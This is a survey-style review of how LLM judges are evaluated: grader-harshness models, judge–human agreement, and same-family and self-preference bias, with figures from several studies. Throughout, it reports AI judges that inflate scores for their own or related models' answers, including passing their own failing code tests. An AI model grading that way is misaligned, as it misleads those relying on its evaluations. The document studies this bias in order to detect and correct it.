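The data is a table with one row per score. Each row records the score, who gave it (a named person or judge) and which candidate wrote the answer, and can also include the question and the answer's length. The model assumes that every score reflects a hidden value φ on a continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the visible scores. It estimates the cutpoints c and the effects β together:

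$$\varphi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{candidate}} + \beta_{\text{grader, candidate}}$$

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{score} \le k) = c_k - \varphi$$

The logit converts a probability into a number that can take any value. Suppose the cutpoint between 7 and 8 is 1.0. If an answer has a φ of 0.5 when a person grades it, the chance of a score of 8 or more is 38%. If a lenient judge adds 1.0 to φ, the chance rises to 62%.

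The model estimates each effect and gives a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right. The grader effect is how harsh or lenient a grader is towards all candidates, and the candidate effect is the difference in quality that remains after allowing for this. The combined term measures whether a grader is unusually generous to a particular candidate, an uneven error that can change a ranking. When there are several human and several LLM graders, another version of the model estimates an average for each group and how far each grader departs from it. This helps when some people have rated only a few answers.

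Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method with a fictional researcher, Florence, who grades answers from two models and compares her scores with a judge's. The judge is harsher than she is, but the first model is better even after allowing for that. In a later example, the graders' agreement is below zero on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When Florence uses the fitted model to simulate scores without each grader's average harshness, alpha rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in how harshly the graders scored.

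All of Florence's data is simulated, so the examples show how to use the method, not how well it describes real judges. The effects are in arbitrary units, so a user has to simulate scores to find out what they mean in points. A user also can't tell from the model which grader is right without deciding to treat the human scores as the standard.

### Agreement among judges

Human ratings are expensive, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found that checking a judge against other judges instead can be misleading. The paper covers 42 judges, including fine-tuned versions of the same models, on two sets of questions and answers in Indian languages. The more informative set has 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people and five judges scored each answer for linguistic acceptability, hallucinations (made-up content)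 and task quality (whether the answer meets requirements that a reader can check). The table gives the average correlation between pairs of graders.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with one another. On task quality, the figure was 88%. A team that looked only at the first column would not see this difference.

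Mukherjee and colleagues treat each grader's scores as a vector and measure the angle between vectors. The angle is the arccosine of the absolute correlation, so 0° means the scores are perfectly correlated and 90° means they are uncorrelated. To compare judges and people fairly, they held out one person at a time and measured both that person and the judges against the average of the other two people. The average angle for linguistic acceptability was 75.4° for judges and 64.4° for people, and for task quality it was 60.7° and 56.4°. Rescaling the judges' scores to match the human distribution changed the angles by at most 0.13°, as one would expect if the problem is how the judges order the items rather than the scale they use.

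Averaging more judges helped only up to a point. For task quality, two judges were enough to do better than a single person. For linguistic acceptability, five judges reduced the angle to 67.6°, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reduce it only to 66.5°, which is still worse than one person. For hallucinations, they estimate that unlimited judges would fall short of one person by less than one degree, but that difference is too small to rely on much when it is extrapolated from five judges.

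The contrast between checkable and subjective qualities also rests on only one checkable quality. The difference between judge–judge and judge–human correlation ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. In the second set, on community health, the correlation between judges' scores and human ratings was just 0.093, but the human ratings are merged in the data, so we can't tell how well people agreed with one another.

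Chatbot Arena data shows a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which users agreed with the judges only 60.6% of the time when all twelve judges chose the same answer. The judges may share a bias, or the user may have had unusual taste. With only one vote per contest, we can't tell which. In Han and Kim's own data, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter far more often than chance would predict, yet they shared only one wrong conclusion about the 23 pairs of models. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from individual voters.

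### Human disagreement as a limit

People disagree about tone and helpfulness, so no judge can match all of them. Suppose each person's score is the average opinion plus an independent personal deviation, and two people's scores have a correlation of ρ. A perfect judge that always gave the average opinion would then have a correlation of √ρ with one person. If ρ is 0.36, as it is for linguistic acceptability, the limit is 0.6. Against the average of three people, the limit rises to about 0.79, because averaging cancels out some of the personal deviations. The same judge can therefore look much better just because more people rated each item.

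A judge can seem to outperform people if it is compared with their median rating while they are compared only with one another. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three studies of judges for software tasks. In one, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The judge's agreement with the students' median rating was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the students' agreement with one another was 0.23. But when the reanalysis compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40. This was higher than the judge's 0.28, although the difference was not statistically significant with so few pieces of code.

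Comparing a judge with human raters only on items the raters disagree about is also misleading, because choosing items this way is bound to make those raters look bad. On code summaries that three people had all rated differently, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median rating was above 0.4, while the people's agreement with one another was near zero. He et al. repeated the analysis with a person in the judge's place, using the other two people's disagreement to pick the items, and that person had a similar lead.

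Across all items, the original judges were below the matched human level in all three studies. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. For teams that need a single figure, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, a scale on which 0 is a random scorer and 1 is the agreement between people. It gives less weight to contested items, which in one test made up half of the items but only 17% of the weight.

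Raters sometimes think more than one rating is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that making them choose one hides this. Suppose 40% of raters consider a comment toxic, 30% consider it harmless, and 30% find both answers defensible. If the last group chooses at random, "toxic" wins with 55% of the votes. If they all choose "harmless", "toxic" loses with 40%. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, and we can't tell from the forced answers how the last group chose.

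Forcing raters to pick one answer can change which judge a team selects. In Guerdan and colleagues' toxicity test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small ranked seventh when raters had to pick one answer. When raters could mark every reasonable answer, Mistral ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. A "maybe" option, with instructions on when to use it, is an easy way to collect the information that forced choice leaves out.

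### Predicting the spread of opinion

If people split 50/50 on which of two replies sounds friendlier, a judge that just picks one describes their opinion poorly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that a judge should instead predict the share of people who would prefer each reply. That share differs from the judge's confidence in its own verdict, since a judge can be certain that people are evenly divided.

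Their argument uses scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. Let q be the share of people who prefer the second answer and p the judge's prediction. If a random person's preference counts as 1 for the second answer and 0 for the first, the expected squared error is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first part is zero only when p equals q. The second part comes from human disagreement, and no judge can remove it. If people split 80/20, a judge that predicts 0.8 has an expected error of 0.16, while one that names only the winner has 0.20. If they split evenly, a judge that predicts 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, while one that picks a side has 0.50. Unless people are unanimous, a single verdict always has a larger expected error than a correct prediction of the split. The company can still get a verdict from the prediction by checking whether it is above one half.

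Li and colleagues trained two small models to predict how raters divide. For Gemma 2 9B, training reduced the mean squared error of the predicted shares to 0.076, from 0.107 with the best prompting method. A simple adjustment to the untrained model's probabilities reduced it to 0.084, most of the same improvement. Training on one label for each of 50,000 pairs worked better than training on ten labels for each of 5,000. But nearly all the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so the study doesn't show that the trained judges can predict how real people divide.

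A panel of LLM judges doesn't substitute well for a crowd of people either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label short texts in three tasks on what follows from or best explains a statement. They then compared how the models' labels were split with how many people's labels were split. The panel estimated the human split about as accurately as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would, depending on the task. Adding more models of the same kind would raise the upper figure only to about 4.0. These tasks have fixed labels and differ a lot from rating tone, but the results suggest that a few extra human ratings per answer are more useful than a large panel.

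## Telling same-family favouritism from real quality

The help-desk company's judge gave its highest average score, 8.4, to the chatbot made by the judge's developer. But even a fair judge will often rank its own developer's chatbot first, because developers that make good judges usually make good chatbots too.

A common measure of self-preference is the difference between the scores a judge gives its own answers and the scores it gives other models' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Surface* that this difference also grows when the judge's answers are better, even if the judge has no bias.

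How often a judge ranks its own answers above others also isn't enough to tell whether it favours them unfairly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, yet it still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

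To separate favouritism from quality, researchers compare a judge's scores with human scores, with other judges' verdicts on the same answers, or with the judge's own verdicts on similar answers by other models.

### Adjusting for human scores

If people have rated the answers, a regression can estimate whether the judge gives its relatives more than their human ratings would predict. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services use this one:

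$$\text{judge score} = \alpha + \delta_{\text{judge}} + \beta_{\text{judge}}\cdot\text{human score} + \gamma_{\text{judge}}\cdot\text{own} + \lambda_{\text{family}}\cdot\text{relative} + \eta_{\text{quality}} + \varepsilon$$

Here α is a starting level shared by all judges, and δ is how lenient or harsh a judge is overall. β is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one point. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra credit a judge gives its own answers. "Relative" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer, so λ is the extra credit it gives answers from those models. The term η accounts for judges scoring some qualities, such as conciseness, higher or lower than people do, and ε is whatever is left.

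Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated judge. With the other terms left out, it multiplies the human score by 0.8 (β) and adds 0.25 (γ) if the answer is its own. If people give 0.5 to both the judge's answer and another model's, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. If people instead give the judge's answer 0.2, the judge gives it 0.41, almost the same as the other model's better answer, and someone who looked only at the judge's scores would see no favouritism. If people give the judge's answer 0.8, the judge gives it 0.89, and only about half of its lead over the other answer is favouritism.

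The real data consists of 596 prompts, mostly open questions and the rest news articles to summarise. Nine models (three Claude, two GPT, two Llama 3 and two Mistral) answered every prompt. Three trained people and all nine models rated each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities (completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness). The human score was the average of the three people's ratings.

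GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than expected from the human ratings. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. But all the Claude and GPT judges tended to favour other models from their own family, so testing Claude v2 only on its own answers would have missed its favouritism. The Llama and Mistral judges did not favour other models from their own families.

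Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings predicted, mainly on faithfulness, which means sticking to the information given. People saw little difference in faithfulness between the models, but the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers.

A typical self-preference was small, about 0.02 points, and most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was also about 0.02, so favouritism of this size could change which of the two ranks higher.

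The results hardly changed when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, and stayed similar when they took the reference scores from judges in an unrelated family instead of from people. When they excluded the weakest models' answers, self-preference shrank slightly but remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The regression's main weakness is that it can adjust only for the quality that human scores capture. If one chatbot is a full point better than another but the raters notice only half of that, a fair judge that scores the full difference will look biased. The raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, although it was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. Part of the estimated favouritism may therefore be real quality that the raters missed.

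The help-desk company can fit a simpler version of this regression if people have rated answers from all three chatbots. With one judge and only one related chatbot, it can estimate how much the judge overrates that chatbot, but it can't tell whether the family connection is the reason. Something about the chatbot's style may be raising its scores instead. The reason matters little for choosing a chatbot, since the score is too high either way.

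### Same answers, different judges

A team without human ratings can have several judges score the same answers. An answer's quality is the same whichever judge scores it, so quality alone can't explain why one judge scores it higher than the others do.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models for same-family favouritism: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge assessed its own answers, so any favouritism measured was toward other models in the judge's family.

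In each pair, a candidate scores 1 for winning in both orders, 0 for losing in both, and 0.5 if the two orders produce different winners. A judge's support for a candidate is the candidate's average score over its three comparisons. Each judge's support for the four candidates adds up to 2, because the six pairs award six points in total and each candidate's points are divided by three.

The obvious way to measure favouritism is to compare the score a judge gives the candidate from its own family with the average score it gives the others. The Qwen judge gave the Qwen candidate 0.620 and the other three an average of 0.460, so it seems to favour the Qwen candidate by 0.160. The Yi judge gave the Yi candidate 0.497 and the other three an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004, so it seems almost perfectly fair.

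But Qwen was the strongest candidate and Yi the weakest. The other three judges gave Qwen an average of 0.544 and Yi an average of 0.421. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, so both judges favoured their own family's candidate by the same amount, 0.076.

| Candidate | Support from related judge | Related judge's average for other candidates | Other judges' average for this candidate | Difference between candidates | Difference between judges |
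|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Llama's last figure differs by 0.001 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

A short derivation shows why the calculations differ. Write the support that judge j gives candidate c as

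$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_{jc}$$

where b is the candidate's general strength and g is the extra support from this particular judge. The b values add up to zero across candidates, and the g values add up to zero across both candidates and judges. If a candidate has strength b, the other three therefore average −b/3, and the same holds for g. For a judge and its relative, this gives

$$\text{difference between candidates} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b+g) \qquad \text{difference between judges} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,g$$

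Only the first formula includes the candidate's strength. Qwen's strength adds 0.084 to the true favouritism of 0.076, giving 0.160. Yi's weakness subtracts 0.080 from the same 0.076, giving −0.004. Across the four families, the difference between candidates correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' strength, so it mostly measured quality.

Overall, candidates received an average support of 0.551 from related judges and 0.483 from unrelated ones, a lift of 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The lift was significant for all four families and smallest for Llama. Awuni and colleagues compared the overall lift with the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking based on pairwise judging. It was larger than eight of the nine gaps, although the two scales are not the same.

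This method shows that judges disagree, but not which of them is right. If the other three judges undervalue Yi's answers, the Yi judge may be the accurate one. Awuni and colleagues therefore had two researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had usable verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, judges favoured answers from their own model family by 0.370 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even chance of winning into 59%. If those answers had been better, adding the human verdict to the statistical model should have reduced this figure, but it rose slightly, to 0.382. The check has limited power because the researchers disagreed on about a third of the pairs and their verdicts don't capture small differences in quality.

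Position bias was a bigger problem than favouritism for some of these judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall, 42.1% for the Qwen judge and 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random inconsistency can't explain a figure above 50%. If a judge independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time, whatever the content, would produce Gemma's figure.

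These reversals also affect the measured lift, because each reversed pair counts as 0.5 and adds nothing to it. The lift was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but that isn't a better estimate, because the Qwen judge supplied many more of those pairs than the Gemma judge did.

Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of judges from all four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. The result, a win or a tie, changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of these changes come from differences in the judges' tastes and position biases rather than from favouritism. A panel of Gemma judges alone disagreed with the four-family panel on 58.3% of comparisons, and much of that disagreement comes from Gemma's tendency to pick the first answer.

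A partial repeat of the experiment, using four smaller judges at higher numerical precision, gave a lift of 6.6 points. This time, only Gemma and Yi individually showed a clear effect. Across 72 ways of analysing the main data, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. Part of the lift may arise because text from their own family is more predictable to the judges.

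### Harsh and lenient judges

Scores out of 10 need more care than pairwise comparisons, where a loss for one candidate is a win for another, because a judge can score every candidate too harshly or too generously. Suppose an unrelated judge gives the help-desk chatbots 7.1, 7.3 and 7.0. The company's judge gave the first chatbot 8.4, which is 1.3 points more, but it also gave the others about a point more.

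To allow for this, the company can compare the first chatbot's lead under each judge. The related judge scores it 0.3 points above the average of the other two (8.4 against 8.1), while the unrelated judge scores it 0.05 points below (7.1 against 7.15). The related judge therefore gives it an extra 0.35 points, which is more than its 0.2-point lead over the second chatbot.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) applies this type of test to a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. It compares two versions of the chatbot, one built on IBM's Granite and one on Qwen. A judge counted as biased only if the gap between its scores for the two versions differed clearly from the gap in a control judge's scores. None of the five judges met that criterion, but the study is small, and no dental expert has graded the answers.

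*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, makes a similar adjustment by regression. It controls for each judge's strictness and each candidate's overall failure rate, then estimates any remaining effect of judge and candidate sharing a family. Its judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were somewhat less likely to call their own family's answers unacceptable.

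A judge that gives all candidates similar scores can still look biased after this adjustment, because it appears to favour any weak candidate. In the MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues, the Qwen judge gave every candidate about 8. It put the small Qwen model 0.08 points above the average of the other four candidates, while the Claude judge put it 2.25 points below. This 2.3-point gap may not all be favouritism, since the same calculation makes the Qwen judge appear to favour even the unrelated Llama model by about 0.55 points.

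Ranks avoid the problem of different scales. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank given by the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the judge that wrote it. If the others place an answer fourth on average and its author places it third, the result is +1. The judges didn't know which model had written which answer, and each saw the answers in random order.

| Judge | Places higher than other judges put its answers | Points higher on a 0–5 scale | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
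|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Raw scores can hide this preference. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, which alone would suggest a bias against itself. But it ranked them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, presumably because it scored the competing answers even more harshly.

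Judges also ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues say they can't separate favouritism towards a judge's own answer from favouritism towards its relative's. But if the judges had favoured only their own answers, including their relatives' answers should have roughly halved the figure. It stayed about the same, which suggests that they favoured relatives too.

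A second experiment, with 200 simulated consultations, shows that win rates can be a poor measure of favouritism. The judges ranked the same conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations fell from first place overall at two turns to last at eight, and its win rate for its own work, meaning the share of competing conversations it ranked below its own, fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. But at every length it ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did. Across all judges and lengths, judges ranked their own conversations an average of 0.58 places higher than the other judges did, about half the gap for single answers.

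Ansari and colleagues have not finished collecting doctors' ratings, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher. With that caveat, their results are the best evidence that self-preference persists in recent models.

Other tests of recent judges are smaller, and their results are more mixed. In *Re-Search* (2026), which tests models with a questioning game about research ideas, three judges each rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. This had little effect on the ranking. GPT-5.4 came first under every judge, and the Qwen judge ranked its own family last.

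*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents know when not to act. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 51.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2% with GLM-5, so *AgentAbstain* gives no sign of favouritism. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge preferred feedback from Qwen models 2.78 percentage points less often than the other judges did.

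### An equally wrong answer from another model

A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right answer, so a vote for its own wrong answer may be a guess rather than favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test for this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a correct one. It then compares the stand-in with the same correct answer. For tasks without a right answer, "wrong" means that the answer lost to the reference answer according to other models. Self-preference is the average of

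$$P(\text{judge votes for its own answer}) - P(\text{judge votes for the stand-in})$$

over all such questions. If there are several suitable stand-ins, Roytburg and colleagues average the votes for them. They also show every pair in both orders.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, voted for its own worse answer 39.1% of the time on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. It also voted for the stand-ins 32.3% of the time, which leaves a self-preference of only 6.8 points. Gemma 2 9B voted for its own answers 43.5% of the time and for the stand-ins 20.6% of the time, a self-preference of 22.9 points.

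Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. The stand-ins reduced measured self-preference by 89.6% on average. That average includes reductions above 100%, which occur when the judge prefers the stand-ins to its own answers. About half the experiments still showed a significant self-preference, and 44% showed none or a negative one.

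The correction also changes which judges look most biased. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen 2.5's remaining self-preference rose steadily with model size, from 2.8 points for the smallest version to 19.3 for the largest. The correction removed less of the bias on subjective tasks, 79% on AlpacaEval compared with 99% on mathematics, and five of the eight AlpacaEval judges still showed a significant preference. A company that scores helpfulness may therefore still have biased judges after applying the correction.

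The results for news summaries were strongly negative. In the new test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been judges in an earlier, influential study of self-preference, voted for their own losing summaries about half the time but for the stand-ins 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

| Summaries | Judge | Votes for own losing summary | Difference from stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
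| CNN/Daily Mail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | −22.2 points |
| BBC (XSum) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| BBC (XSum) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.0% | −19.8 points |

These figures don't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was biased against itself. Two summaries can both lose to a third and still differ in quality. GPT-4's stand-ins came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better. The experiments are also small, with 59 to 173 losing summaries each.

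Roytburg and colleagues checked how well their stand-ins matched the judges and found that a judge's success rate correlated with that of its stand-ins (0.85). For the tasks with right answers, they also tried using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only those closest to it in ability. The overall pattern stayed similar, though some individual estimates changed sign.

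Some stand-ins belonged to the judge's own family. If the judge favours other models in its family, subtracting its votes for these stand-ins would hide part of the bias. Leaving them out made little difference, but the test still measures self-preference and provides little evidence of how a judge treats other models in its family.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also compares a judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on other models' answers, but it matches the answers by quality score. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged pairs of equally good answers, some of which included its own answer.

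Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs. In pairs without its own answer, it chose a given answer in both orders 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both orders in only 19.3% of pairs, compared with 42.2% for a given answer in pairs without its own, so its self-preference was −22.9 points.

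These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro being right about which answers are equally good. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude was right to prefer the others. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.658. In a check on difficult cases, three experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. The data also doesn't show whether unrelated judges would have preferred LongCat's answers too, which a comparison between judges would test.

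### Whether the findings conflict

Awuni and colleagues found favouritism in every family they tested, while Roytburg and colleagues' correction removed about 90% of measured self-preference. These findings are compatible. The 90% applies to a crude measure that counts every vote a judge casts for its own wrong answer, including lucky guesses. The 6.7-point lift remains after a comparison with other judges, so there's no reason to cut it by 90%. On AlpacaEval, the self-preference left after Roytburg and colleagues' correction averages 6.6 points across the eight judges. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity is partly a coincidence, but the remaining 6.6 points show that a 90% reduction can leave an effect large enough to matter.

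The studies also cover different situations. Awuni and colleagues' judges never assessed their own answers. Roytburg and colleagues looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Spiliopoulou and colleagues included all answers and separated a judge's own answers from those of other models in its family. A judge that favours its own answers when it is unsure, but scores other models in its family like any others, could get a different result in each study.

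The studies also differ in how they measure quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings. Awuni and colleagues used the other judges' verdicts, with human verdicts as a check. Roytburg and colleagues used correct answers for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, but other language models' verdicts for helpfulness, translations and summaries. Another model's verdict may contain the same bias as the judge being tested, and there is no correct answer for something like a friendly tone.

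Studies agree about some model families and disagree about others. Llama judges showed no preference for relatives in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study and the smallest lift in Awuni and colleagues' study. Gemma judges favoured themselves or their relatives in all three studies that found a clear effect for them, including Yang and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet's results vary more. Version 3.5 favoured itself, version 4.5 favoured others, and version 5 favoured itself. Each result comes from a different method, so it's unclear how much the models changed. A company can't assume that a new version of its judge has the same bias as the old one.

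The judges in the three main studies date mostly from 2023 to 2025. Ansari and colleagues show that newer models can still favour their own answers, but so far they have measured answer quality only by other models' judgments. Nobody has yet run a large test of current judges that both compares them with one another and includes a full set of human ratings.

The help-desk company's cheapest test is to have an unrelated judge score the same answers and compare the first chatbot's lead under both judges. Ansari and colleagues estimate that about 120 questions are enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If the first chatbot leads only under the related judge, the company should have people rate a random sample of answers from all three chatbots, because it can't tell from the two judges' scores alone which judge is right.

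## Same-family favouritism in checklist grading

Pombal and colleagues found that many of the 12 models they tested favoured themselves or models from their own family, even when grading against a checklist of entirely objective criteria. Such a checklist leaves a judge less room for taste. If the help-desk company asks whether an answer gives the returns deadline, for example, the right verdict doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. Each model served as both judge and candidate: three Gemma 3 models, three Qwen 3 models, two Llama 4 models, GPT-5, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

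The study looks at the criteria that a candidate fails and counts how often a judge wrongly passes them. To allow for lenient judges, Pombal and colleagues compare the rate for the judge's own answers with the average rate for models outside its family:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes}}$$

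If a judge passes 20% of its own failures and 10% of those by unrelated models, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. A second version of the ratio uses answers from other models in the judge's family instead of the judge's own.

### Criteria that a program can check

IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were clearly above it. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its 95% interval is wide (0.48 to 2.53) because it failed only 32 criteria as a candidate, 7 of which it wrongly passed as a judge.

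The effects were larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues used 177 problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether a candidate's program passed each test.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 5.97 |
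| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 15.8 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 15.7 | 1.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 4.9 | 1.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 11.4 | 1.17 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 2.3 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | −1.8 | 0.97 |
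| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |

The top eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 stands out, largely because its denominator is small. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku passed the same share of their own failures, 38.0%, but Haiku passed 22.3% of unrelated models' failures, while GPT-5, the most accurate judge in the study, passed only 1.9%. Two more mistakes per hundred on unrelated models' failures would have roughly halved GPT-5's ratio. The difference between the two pass rates in percentage points is less sensitive to a small denominator, and it ranks the judges differently. GPT-oss-120B's ratio is more than four times Llama 4 Maverick's, but Maverick has the larger difference.

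Even a ratio of 20 may change the final score by only a few points. GPT-5's own programs failed only 337 tests, and as the judge it wrongly passed 128 of these, which adds 2.3 percentage points to its pass rate. Its mistakes on unrelated models' programs add about 0.4 points to each of their pass rates. That difference of nearly 2 points could still decide a close ranking.

Strong models may also make subtler mistakes that any judge would struggle to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 for programs judged correctly 50% to 70% of the time, and 7 for those judged correctly 70% to 80% of the time. In the 80% to 90% group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to between 1 and 2 on the harder programs, too close to 1 to show favouritism, but was higher on the easier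 ones. Claude Sonnet's stayed between 1.3 and 2.8. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect.

A stricter check used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet (209 tests) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (247 tests). The check resembles the stand-in control of Roytburg and colleagues, but two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle. GPT-5 may also repeat, when judging, the misunderstanding that led to its faulty program, and so miss the error even if it has no preference for its own style.

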